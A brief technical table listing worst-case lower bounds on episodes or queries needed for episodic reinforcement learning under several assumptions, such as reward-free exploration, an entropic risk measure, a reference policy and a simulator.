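The table gives the worst-case lower bounds for stage-dependent transitions, without constants. The entropic row is for small ε and large |β|G.

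| Assumption | Lower bound | Source of the new factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes | – |
| Rewards revealed after exploration | H³S²A/ε² episodes | S: each action has on the order of S unknown transition probabilities |
| Entropic risk measure | HSA e^(\|β\|G) log(1/δ)/(β²ε²) episodes | e^(\|β\|G): the decisive success or failure is rare |
| Reference policy with known C* | H³S min(C*, A)/ε² episodes | min(C*, A): only this many actions remain to be tested in each place |
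| Simulator | H⁴SA/ε² queries | H: an episode contains H transitions, a query only one |
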